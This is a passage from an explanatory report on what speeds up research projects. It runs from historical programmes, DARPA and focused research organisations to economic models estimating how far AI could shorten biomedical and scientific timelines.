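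Famous programmes can give the impression that tight deadlines work, and these figures help correct it, because a sponsor who sets a tight deadline will usually miss it. But the figures compare projects with their own plans instead of with a baseline for speed, and a project can be fast even if it runs late. The atomic bomb project was fast despite missing several of its dates. Most of the projects in the sample also used known methods, which makes planning more useful than it would have been at Los Alamos. The sample is not random, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

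*Team-Level Predictors of Innovation at Work* (Hülsheger, Anderson and Salgado, 2009) combined 104 independent studies. A clear shared vision had one of the strongest correlations with innovation, at 0.49 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.63), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Team members' dependence on one another to reach their goals had a weaker correlation with innovation, at 0.28.

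A correlation of 0.49 means differences in vision account for about 24 per cent (0.49 squared) of the variation in innovation. This fits the importance of a clear goal in the historical programmes, but it doesn't prove that vision causes innovation, because a team may see its purpose more clearly when its work is going well. Results also differed substantially depending on whether teams rated their own innovation or someone else did. Most of the studies covered ordinary workplaces, and they measured innovation, not speed.

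*Understanding Antecedents of New Product Development Speed* (Jiyao Chen, Richard Damanpour and Richard Reilly, 2010) is a meta-analysis of 17 possible influences on how fast firms develop new products. The way a firm ran the work and the qualities of its team predicted speed more consistently than its strategy or the type of project. But firms mostly develop products they already know are feasible, so these studies can't show what effect organisation has when the groundwork is missing.

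In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) compared team sizes across more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Small teams more often produced work that later researchers cited instead of the earlier work it built on, while large teams more often extended existing ideas. This supports using small teams to develop new ideas, but the researchers did not measure how long the work took.

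### DARPA's programme managers

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tries to make some of these features permanent. The US government founded it in 1958, after Sputnik. It has about 100 programme managers, most of whom stay for three to five years. A manager proposes a goal, wins a budget, then chooses outside teams to do the work. DARPA often funds several teams at once, and a manager can stop paying one that falls behind. The short terms bring in people with recent experience and give them a reason to hurry.

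One success was the ARPAnet, the computer network that preceded the internet. In 1969, the engineering firm BBN delivered the first of the small computers that linked the network's sites, about eight months after starting work. FreakTakes' *Everything Old is New Again*, an essay on past research organisations, reports that only about eight people had primary responsibility for these machines. Their leader wanted everyone on the team to understand the whole project, so the programmers knew about hardware and the hardware engineers could program.

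DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle, a self-driving project of the 1980s, went less well. The main contractor, Martin Marietta, pressed DARPA for concrete intermediate targets. It then found ways to meet them without using the best work of the vision researchers DARPA was also funding, and DARPA dropped the company after the first stage. A clear test can therefore misdirect a project if a team can pass it without making progress on the real goal.

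Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University persuaded DARPA to pay for their own vehicles, on which they could test new vision software quickly. The manager hired to run the work recalled that his boss did not care how many papers he wrote, as long as the vehicle moved down the road. FreakTakes credits this group with much of the groundwork for later self-driving cars.

A list of DARPA's famous successes has the same selection problem as any other list of successes. A study of ARPA-E, an energy agency modelled on DARPA, is more informative because it includes comparison groups. Anna Goldstein and colleagues (2020) followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. These firms patented more than both rejected applicants and comparable clean-energy start-ups. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not detectably better than the comparable start-ups. The DARPA model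 may therefore help firms invent things but not find the customers they need afterwards.

### Focused research organisations

Some scientific tools need more engineering than a university group can provide but offer too little profit for a company. Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded the non-profit Convergent Research in 2021 to build such tools through focused research organisations. Each has 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years to remove one bottleneck. Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025), in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, describe what the first ones had achieved:

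| Organisation | Aim | Progress by autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean FRO | Better software for computer-checked mathematics | Leading mathematicians and AI developers used it |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Make protein measurements in single cells 100 times cheaper and more accurate | Could process over 27 times as many samples at once |
| E11 Bio | Cut the cost of mapping brain wiring a hundredfold | New methods for labelling and tracing neurons |
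| EvE Bio | Map how existing drugs act on the body | Largest public dataset on approved drugs and human receptors |
| Dragonfly | Build a telescope to map faint ordinary matter and dark matter | A prototype made its first observations |

The founders first copied DARPA's practice of setting precise targets years ahead, but found research too unpredictable for this. They now keep the final aim fixed, revise the near-term goals several times a year, and decide at set points whether to abandon the project. The nuclear aircraft project, by contrast, kept changing its final aim.

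These are useful early results, though they come from the people who run the programme. Most are steps towards the stated aims, and nobody has compared them with what universities would have done with the same money. The Lean FRO also built on considerable earlier work, because Leonardo de Moura had started the Lean software at Microsoft in 2013.

Governments have begun to copy the model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Convergent received nearly 100 applications for a joint scheme and chose five founding teams. The British government also gave initial support to Bind Research, which works on proteins that are hard to target with drugs. In 2025 the White House recommended long-term agreements with such organisations. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that only 100 to 200 missing tools currently suit this format, so they don't propose it as a replacement for ordinary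 research.

### Have fast physical projects become rarer?

Eight of the nine construction projects on Collison's list date from before 1970, the earliest being the Eiffel Tower, begun in 1887. The exception is France's first high-speed railway. If the rate had stayed the same after 1970, the list would have about five projects from that period instead of one.

That comparison is weak, because the list is a personal selection of successes. People remember the Empire State Building and forget slow projects of the same period, such as the Second Avenue subway, which New York was already planning in the 1920s. Also, three of the eight early projects were military: a shipyard, the Pentagon and the road to Alaska.

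The subway comparison on the list measures the two projects from different stages. New York opened 28 stations 4.7 years after awarding its first contract in 1900, while the figure of almost 17 years for three stations on Second Avenue starts from the decision to build them. The city awarded the first construction contract for those three in 2007 and opened them just under ten years later. Measured from the first contract, the modern project took about twice as long to open about a ninth as many stations. The methods also differed, since the early builders mostly dug up the streets while the later ones tunnelled far below them.

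Following a single type of project over time gives better evidence. Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow (2023) found in *Infrastructure Costs* that spending per mile on US interstate highways, adjusted for inflation, more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. Wages and material prices explained little of the increase. These figures measure cost rather than speed, but they suggest that American construction did become harder and that the pattern is not only due to Collison's choice of examples.

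The explanations Collison lists include red tape, which some writers say changed in character in the 1960s. Since 1970 federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects, and the most detailed studies finished between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average. A related explanation is that interest groups accumulate in stable societies until many of them can block a project. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls the result a "vetocracy". Brooks and Liscow's findings fit this explanation, since costs rose as residents gained more power to object. But incomes and house prices were rising too, and wealthier people may demand quieter and less disruptive roads.

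Rules do not fully explain the slowdown. The transport writer Alon Levy points out that trains have become slower to operate as well as to build, and construction permits can't be the reason for that. The slowdown is also not universal. China has built more than 40,000 kilometres of high-speed railway since 2008, so modern technology does not prevent fast construction where a government can obtain land and overrule objections.

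Some past projects gained speed by imposing hardship on other people. In 1942 the builders of the Marinship yard in California waited only two weeks for 42 families to leave their homes. Stronger rights for residents slow such projects, and many people would consider the delay justified. The case for reform is stronger where delay protects nobody, for example when agencies review the same plan one after another instead of together.

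A slowdown in construction would not by itself mean that research has slowed. Collison's later entries are mostly software and consumer products, which need little land and few permits. The COVID-19 vaccines did need permission from regulators, but the firms still developed them in record time.

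## How much of a research project's calendar could AI remove?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times. The 5 to 10 years would start once what he calls powerful AI exists. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and could work alone on tasks for days or weeks, order materials, and direct laboratory robots or human staff. It would run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, or considerably further.

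Amodei's company sells AI, so he has an interest in high expectations. But he also lists what would hold such a system back:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals don't grow faster for a cleverer experimenter, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
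- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- People set limits through laws, ethics and habits, including the rules on clinical trials.
- Physical laws restrict, for example, how many transistors fit on a chip.

Amodei expects some of these limits to loosen over time. AI might, for instance, develop tests on cells that replace animal experiments.

He bases the tenfold figure on major discoveries in biology, such as new ways to edit genes or observe cells. He estimates that these come about once a year and arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks researchers could have made many of them sooner. Biologists learned of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He also thinks that most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue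 many at once. But he is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, because some discoveries build on others and experiments take time.

This forecast is about a whole field, so it could come true without any single project getting faster. If AI let biologists run ten times as many good projects at once, they would make about ten times as many discoveries a year, even if each project took as long as before. The limit is the length of the chains in which one discovery makes the next possible. If each step takes at least a year, a chain can advance at most ten steps in ten years. The mRNA vaccines suggest that some chains are short, since researchers worked on the three main problems behind them in overlapping years. But one technology is weak evidence about biology as a whole.

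### How fixed time limits the speed-up

Non-compressible time is the part of a project that physical, biological or legal processes fix, so that more labour or intelligence doesn't shorten it under current methods. If AI speeds up everything else, the project takes:

total time = compressible time ÷ acceleration + non-compressible time

Suppose a project takes 20 months, of which 5 are non-compressible. If AI makes the other 15 months of work ten times as fast, the project takes 15 ÷ 10 + 5 = 6.5 months, a speed-up factor of 3.1. If AI makes that work a hundred times as fast, the project takes 5.15 months, a factor of 3.9. Even if that work took no time, the project would take 5 months, so the factor cannot exceed 4.

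Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, applied this formula to biomedical research. They first reviewed the literature for measurements of how much AI and laboratory automation speed up particular tasks, and found 20 figures in 16 publications from the five years to March 2025.

Most of the figures were either low or very high. At the low end, AI cut the time to analyse one kind of cell measurement from 10 to 20 minutes to 5. At the high end, an AI system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Hebenstreit and colleagues used the low figures to set a factor of 2 for the AI of the time, for both cognitive and physical work, and the high figures to set maximum future factors of 100 for cognitive work and 25 for physical work.

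They then imagined a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work. Three of the physical months cannot be compressed because living things need time to grow or respond. The table gives the length of the project in months.

| | Physical work unchanged | Physical work 2 times as fast | Physical work 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
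| Cognitive work unchanged | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times as fast | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

With both maximum factors, the project takes 24 ÷ 100 + 9 ÷ 25 + 3 = 3.6 months, which is 10 times as fast. The fixed 3 months rise from 8 per cent of the project's length to 83 per cent. An AI that sped up only the thinking would leave a year of laboratory work and make the project about three times as fast.

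The answer depends heavily on the assumed number of fixed months. If 6 of the 12 months of physical work could not be shortened, the project would take 6.5 months, a speed-up factor of 5.6.

### What the high factors leave out

Some of the high speedup factors measure how much work a system completes rather than how soon a project ends. One automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times as fast as a person who needs half a day for each. It did this by handling 16 samples in parallel. The machine would have been only about four times as fast as a laboratory with ten chemists sharing the work.

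A large speedup in one task can also produce a much smaller speedup in the whole project. A company that runs automated laboratories for remote customers claimed to produce publishable data in 24 hours instead of three months, or 90 times as fast. But by its own figures, the time to publication fell only by about half, from 1.96 years to one year.

Most of the time spent on ethics approval and publication is waiting, but Hebenstreit and colleagues also count it as cognitive work that AI could make 100 times as fast. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. In one study they cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers typically spend only about six hours on each round. Faster reading would save a few of those hours, but the rest of the wait would shrink only if journals changed how they work. If 6 of the 24 cognitive months were waiting of this kind, the project would take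 9.5 months at the maximum factors, and the speed-up factor would be 3.8.

Publication delays matter less for the next experiment, however, because researchers can post a draft online when they finish it, and others can build on it while the journal decides. The delay holds up the research only when someone needs the journal's approval before continuing.

### Eight researchers' doubts

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight biomedical researchers whether the maximum factors were plausible for a project each had led and published. Those projects took 72 months on average, twice as long as the imagined one, and 73 per cent of the time went on cognitive work.

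Seven of the eight thought the factor for carrying out experiments was too high, and seven thought the same of the factor for generating hypotheses. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought that factor was too high as well. They were more open to large gains in paperwork. Four of seven found the factor for ethics approval plausible, and four of eight found the one for writing manuscripts plausible.

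One researcher pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. Another had studied a treatment's effect after three months, which nobody can observe sooner. All eight researchers rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

Their doubts about blood samples and follow-up periods come from direct experience, and a better AI would not remove them. Their doubts about hypotheses are weaker evidence, because they were guessing what a much more capable AI could do.

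Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that eight people are too few to represent the field, and that studies that find large speed-ups may be more likely to be published. Real projects also switch between thinking and experimenting. The formula treats tasks as if one person did them in sequence, which ignores both teamwork and idle time, though the researchers expect these errors to partly cancel out. They also left out changes of method, such as replacing animal experiments with simulations, which could shorten the three fixed months. The factor of 10 is therefore a limit for research as it is done today, and may not be permanent.

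### What AI could have saved Moderna

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine allows the same calculation with real dates. The company shipped the first doses for a trial 45 days after the virus's genome appeared online and had its first efficacy result on day 311. If all the work before that shipment had taken no time, the result would have come after 266 days, a speed-up factor of about 1.17.

Even this overstates how much time AI could save, because Moderna needed only 3 of the 45 days to settle the design. According to Gigafact, a fact-checking site, the company finished making the first batch on 7 February, 25 days after settling the design, and shipped it 17 days later.

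The next table removes more of the schedule, one stage at a time. Each row includes the savings in the rows above it.

| Work that takes no time | Days to first efficacy result | Speed-up factor | Days to US authorisation | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 311 | 1.0 | 343 | 1.0 |
| Everything before the first shipment | 266 | 1.17 | 298 | 1.15 |
| The wait from shipment to first injection | 245 | 1.27 | 277 | 1.24 |
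| Regulatory work after the efficacy result | 245 | 1.27 | 245 | 1.40 |
| Everything from the first injection to phase 3 | 112 | 2.8 | 112 | 3.1 |

The authorisation dates in the last two rows might have broken the FDA's rule on two months of safety data.

The last row shows by far the biggest saving. Moderna gave its first injection 133 days before it began phase 3, and used the time to check safety and choose a dose. AI could remove that stage only if it predicted a safe and effective dose so reliably that regulators would let a firm give it to thousands of people without first testing it on a few.

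Amodei thinks regulators arguably should have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months instead of nine. He seems to be counting from the first injection. Two months after that, Moderna had not yet started phase 3, so regulators would have had to rely on early safety data and signs of an immune response. Approving them then may have been right in a pandemic, but it would have saved time by accepting more risk, a choice people could have made without AI.

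CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, estimated that a firm using all the best practices of 2020 would need about 250 to 300 days if it had to complete phase 3 trials first. The quickest COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days by CEPI's count, so the work would be sped up by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3.

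To reach 100 days, CEPI would do much of the work before the outbreak. Researchers would already have prototype vaccines against related viruses and a network of trial sites. They would then need about five weeks to adapt a prototype, eight to test it and one to get emergency approval for the people at highest risk. Regulators would base their decision on the immune response, and evidence of protection would come later.

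AI could help most with preparation. CEPI suggests using computer models to look for early signs in the blood that a vaccine will protect people. It also plans a wider AI system for vaccine development, which it describes in *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness*. If this worked, it would save time only in the next emergency.

### Better candidates, smaller trials and faster paperwork

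Choosing better candidates would not have helped Moderna, because its first design worked. In ordinary drug development most candidates fail, so better choices could save whole rounds of testing. If a laboratory tests one drug at a time, each test takes two years, and one drug in ten works, it will wait 20 years on average for a success. If AI raises the success rate to one in five, the average wait falls to 10 years, although each test still takes two. The formula for fixed time leaves out this gain because it holds the number of attempts constant.

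More effective drugs would also need smaller trials. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of patients to detect any benefit. As a rule, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients.

AI can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs without improving the drug. *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model predicts each patient's likely outcome from data available at the start. Adjusting the results for these predictions accounts for some of the random differences between patients, so a smaller trial can give an equally clear answer.

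The saving in time is smaller than the saving in patients. Suppose a trial recruits for 18 months and then follows the last patient for another 18. With a quarter fewer patients, recruitment takes 13.5 months but follow-up still takes 18, so the speed-up factor is only 1.14. Smith and colleagues worked for Unlearn.AI and Parexel, which have a commercial interest in such methods.

Paperwork is easier to automate. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that AI can cut the time for a first draft of a regulatory filing by more than 70 per cent. If the draft delayed a two-year laboratory programme by ten weeks, a 70 per cent cut would save seven weeks, or about 7 per cent of the programme. It would save no calendar time if staff wrote the draft while experiments were still running.

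An AI that improved factories in 2020 could have protected more people sooner without changing the date of authorisation, because production was the bottleneck after that date.

### Why an ordinary project has more time to save

A crisis programme has already removed much of the delay that AI might remove elsewhere. Suppose an ordinary project takes ten years, two of which cannot be shortened. If AI makes the other eight twice as fast, the project takes six years, a speed-up factor of 1.7. Suppose instead that a sponsor runs the same project as an emergency and finishes in three years by overlapping stages and cutting out waiting. Two of the three years are still fixed, so the same AI saves only six months, a speed-up factor of 1.2.

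The Moderna figures therefore probably understate what AI could do for ordinary medical research. But AI couldn't save all the time that an emergency saves. For example, AI could speed up the analysis between trial phases, but firms also pause there to avoid paying for a large trial too early. That pause would be shorter if someone else took the financial risk or if the evidence became convincing sooner.

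### Jones's model of bottlenecks

The formula for fixed time describes one project with a set list of tasks. It doesn't account for AI making some tasks so cheap that researchers can move their money to others. The economic model in Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, does. In that model, how much AI speeds up progress depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

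Jones represents the strength of the bottlenecks with a number, θ (theta), which sets how the results of different tasks combine. At θ = 1, progress is the ordinary average of the tasks, so good work on one makes up for poor work on another. At θ = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the weakest tasks. As θ falls toward negative infinity, progress comes to depend only on the weakest task. Jones assumes that θ is below zero in research.

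Suppose people do all the tasks in a field, and then AI takes over half of them with unlimited productivity. If the total budget stays the same, the field can spend twice as much on each remaining task, because the automated half now costs practically nothing. People then do twice as much work on each remaining task.

If only the weakest task counts, progress doubles. At θ = −1, which gives the harmonic mean, it rises fourfold, because the unlimited output of the automated tasks partly makes up for the limits of the others. The half of the tasks that isn't automated doubles its output and so adds 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.25, to the mean's denominator. The automated half adds nothing, and 1 ÷ 0.25 is 4.

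Jones's general result, his Proposition 1, gives the same numbers. For a budget *D*, progress is proportional to:

*D* ÷ [*s* × *a*^*b* + (1 − *s*) × *h*^*b*]^(1/*b*), where *b* = θ ÷ (θ − 1)

Here *s* is the share of tasks that AI does, *a* is the cost of a unit of work done by AI, and *h* is the cost of a unit done by people. With no AI, the bracketed term is *h*. If AI does half the tasks at no cost, the term becomes *h* × (1/2)^(1/*b*), so progress rises by a factor of 2^(1/*b*).

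| Strength of bottlenecks | 1/*b* | Increase in progress |
|---|---|---|
| θ = −0.5 | 3 | 8 times |
| θ = −1 | 2 | 4 times |
| θ = −3 | 1.33 | 2.5 times |
| θ falls without limit | 1 | 2 times |

These gains depend on the field spending its savings on the remaining tasks. If it could not, progress would only double at θ = −1, and would not rise at all if the weakest task alone determined progress. The fixed-time formula also gives a doubling for a project in which AI makes half of the work instant. That formula is a better guide to a project that is waiting for mice to age, since a bigger budget would not make them age faster, while Jones's model better fits a field that can hire more people to do what AI can't.

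### How much has to change for a tenfold gain

Machines already do part of research. Jones takes equipment and other non-labour costs to be about a third of research spending, and sets θ at −1. On those assumptions, progress would rise only 2.25-fold if machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do. If AI did half of those tasks and only that half improved this much, progress would rise by 44 per cent.

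AI would speed up research much more by taking over work that people do now than by getting better at the tasks it already has. If all machine work became infinitely productive, progress would rise fourfold if AI also took over a quarter of human tasks, and 225-fold if it took over 90 per cent. Even with infinitely productive machine work, a tenfold increase would require AI to take over roughly half of what human researchers do.

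The 225-fold figure also requires infinite productivity from telescopes, microscopes, buildings and everything else that isn't human labour. If half of today's non-labour inputs didn't improve, the same formula would give about 18-fold.

The choice of θ matters as much as the forecast of what AI will be able to do. Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which they estimated θ for hundreds of fields. It was negative in every field, with a median of about −1. They studied how people's contributions combine in a team, so their estimates may be a poor guide to how people and machines combine.

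Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This suggests strong bottlenecks. But computers took over only a few of the field's tasks, so the example doesn't show how a field would respond to a tool that took over most of them at once.

### Whether the novel work has to stay human

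*The Novelty Bottleneck* reaches its tenfold limit by assuming that a tenth of scientific labour is novel and that people must do it in sequence. The underlying model makes five more assumptions:

- A task consists of many roughly independent decisions.
- A constant share of those decisions is unfamiliar to the AI, so people have to make them.
- People have to inspect a share of what the AI produces.
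- The goals come from people, who know what they want.
- The AI does not learn during the task.

It follows almost directly that a task twice as large needs twice as much human effort. Better AI reduces the effort each task needs, but effort still grows in proportion to the task's size. The paper itself describes this as close to bookkeeping, and its simulations illustrate the assumptions rather than test them.

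In the model, AI lets each person produce more, but colleagues then have more output to fit together. In one example, the most capable AI cuts the human work in a project by 90 per cent, and the best team size falls from 100 people to 18. The project finishes only 1.8 times as fast, because the team is smaller and coordination still takes time. The size of this effect depends on the paper's assumptions about coordination.

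People also need to stay involved because AI makes mistakes. If an AI gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch above 80 per cent, someone would have to check its work about every 22 steps.

The tenfold limit fails if AI can do the novel part too. The paper notes that an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a person could fit a year of sequential insights into a few days, and that people are less necessary where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics. In mathematics, AI already does some of the work that the paper reserves for people. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 families of AI-generated mathematical results in October 2026, after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. The average result took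 the equivalent of about three hours of AI thinking.

Amodei and *The Novelty Bottleneck* therefore disagree mainly about what AI can do. He defines powerful AI as better than the best scientists, so it would not have to wait for human insight. It would still have to wait for experiments, which the paper leaves out of its model.

### Fields that depend on experiments

If AI can do nearly all the thinking, the gain in each field depends on how much of the work must be done outside a computer. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, expects mathematics and software to speed up first, because one machine can both propose and test an answer in those fields. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that disciplines will accelerate at different rates, depending on how much they can reduce delays in checking results.

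DeBardeleben expects four things to become scarce once reasoning is plentiful: good choices about what to study, access to the physical world, reliable checking of results, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. He partly accepts the objection that AI would also make choosing and checking easier, since both involve reasoning, but replies that reasoning alone can't produce a measurement that nobody has made.

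Automated laboratories can make some measurements much faster, especially when samples and procedures are standard. They help less when researchers need a rare observation, a field expedition or time on a large shared instrument.

Faster thinking could make the wait for such instruments longer. Suppose a particle accelerator can run 100 experiments a year and receives 100 good proposals a year. If AI raises the number of good proposals to 300, the backlog grows by two years' work every year unless the accelerator's managers turn most of them down. AI could help the managers choose, and simulations could rule out some experiments in advance. A second accelerator would shorten the queue, but someone would first have to pay for it and build it.

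## What do economic models predict if research labour becomes abundant?

Growth economists model the overall pace of technological progress rather than individual projects. In their models, more researchers produce more new technology. If AI could do the thinking part of research, the effective number of researchers might grow by a factor of thousands or millions, far beyond the range of the data behind the models.

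*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses such a model to argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. This is similar to Amodei's forecast for biology but covers all technology. At ten times the historical pace, the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the Trinity test would have taken about eight months.

### The argument for a century in a decade

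Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that AI's research effort was growing about 25-fold a year. In their estimate, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it could run about ten times as many copies of a model of the same ability as a year earlier.

This growth makes little difference to science while AI does little of the thinking. But once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort starts to grow at AI's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades, and perhaps much sooner.

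In the conservative scenario, a shortage of electricity stops developers from training larger models, and AI's research effort grows fivefold a year, rather than 25-fold, once it has caught up with human research effort. Over ten years, that is still an increase of about ten million times. Turning this into a forecast requires a rule for how much progress a given amount of effort produces.

### The idea production function

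Economists call that rule an idea production function. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this one:

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

- **Stepping on toes (λ):** people who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. With λ at 0.75, doubling research effort makes progress only 1.7 times as fast.
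- **Fishing out (β):** researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse set β at 2.4.

Both numbers come from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that the effective number of researchers has risen about 20-fold since 1930 while technology has advanced at a roughly constant rate. They measured technology by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If research effort grows at 4 per cent a year, the equation gives productivity growth of 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year.

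Making progress ten times as fast first requires 21.5 times as much research effort, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Researchers then use up the easy ideas ten times as quickly, so effort has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 per cent to keep up the pace. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29. Together, the two increases multiply effort by about 620, which is the source of the paper's figure of 600.

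Without the sudden jump at the start, the total has to be larger. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the necessary growth at about 100 per cent a year, which is roughly a 1,000-fold rise over the decade. Solving their equation for steady growth gives a somewhat higher requirement:

| Research effort each year, as a multiple of the year before | Total rise over ten years | Progress in ten years, in years at the usual pace |
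|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 1.5-fold | 10 |
| 1.4 | 29-fold | 29 |
| 2 | 1,000-fold | 82 |
| 2.2 | 2,700-fold | 101 |
| 5 | 10 million-fold | 284 |

The paper gives more than 300 years for the last row, but the difference hardly matters because, if the equation is right, even the conservative scenario produces far more than a century of progress.

### The allowance for physical experiments

The equation treats AI's thinking as a full replacement for human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs equipment, physical labour and experiments that take time, and that extra thinking becomes less useful as these run short. In the online version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they allow for this by raising the required increase in effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The extra factor of ten is a deliberately cautious assumption.

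They argue that these limits won't prevent a century of progress in a decade. Overall progress is an average, so fast progress in mathematics, computing and fields that rely on simulation could make up for slow progress elsewhere. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Sponsors would also have a strong reason to buy more equipment.

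The point about averages is correct, but it means the forecast could come true without the progress most people hope for from faster science. MacAskill and Moorhouse say a century of progress could happen even if medicine made none. Representing a bottleneck as a factor of ten is also odd, because it implies that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. In Jones's model, when the remaining tasks strongly limit progress, even unlimited thinking produces only a limited gain.

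A footnote in the paper shows how much the result depends on the shape of the equation. In it, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that progress rises with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. This would happen if AI researchers did the easily divided work first and then had to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. They choose the units so that a small increase in effort has the same effect today as in their main equation.

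The two versions give very different answers for large increases in effort. If fishing out is ignored in both, making progress ten times as fast takes 21.5 times as much effort in the main version and about 160,000 times as much in the logarithmic one. A ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress nearly 180,000 times as fast in the main version and about 13 times as fast in the logarithmic one.

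Research would reach that 13-fold speed only at the end of the decade. If effort grew steadily, progress over the ten years would average about seven times the usual pace, giving 70 years of progress instead of 100. Fishing out would reduce this further. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that in this version the case "no longer seems clear". Past data can't show which equation is right, because a 20-fold increase in researchers is weak evidence about the effects of a ten-million-fold one.

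### Trammell's limit on dividing research

MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the logarithmic objection to the economist Phil Trammell. Trammell makes a stronger version of it in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). In the standard models, technology can advance at any speed given enough researchers. Trammell thinks this is implausible, because only a limited number of researchers can do useful work at any one time.

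For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at the same time, so more engineers could contribute.

Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean anything that helps researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results, including software that manages teams of AI agents. In the model, research is limited by the number of researchers available or the number this technology can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller.

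Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and useful work for 4,000. The number of researchers doubles every year, while the number it can use doubles every two years. After four years both reach 16,000. After ten years the field has about a million researchers but useful work for only 128,000, so nearly nine in ten add nothing.

Trammell applies this to AI that improves AI. Once AI can do all the research, better algorithms let developers run more AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers find still better algorithms. In the standard models this loop keeps accelerating if algorithms have historically improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. Trammell's model adds a further condition:

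| How fast parallelisation technology improves | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | It accelerates as the standard models predict |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort | It still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Its rate may rise, but does not keep rising |

AI research would have limits of this kind even with unlimited chips. Training a model involves calculations that depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more training runs but don't shorten each run. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work.

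AIs doing research should find coordination easier than people do, because new copies can start with everything the old ones know. Trammell expects this to cause a large, one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to share biases, so they may all fail together, as teams that rely on the same theory can. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

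The historical programmes support the idea that extra researchers help more when the work can be divided among them. OSRD's central survey of malaria compounds and the Polaris office's fixed interfaces both let many groups work in parallel. Radar was harder to divide, so OSRD kept its development together. Without a good way to divide the work, adding people can even slow a project down (Brooks's law).

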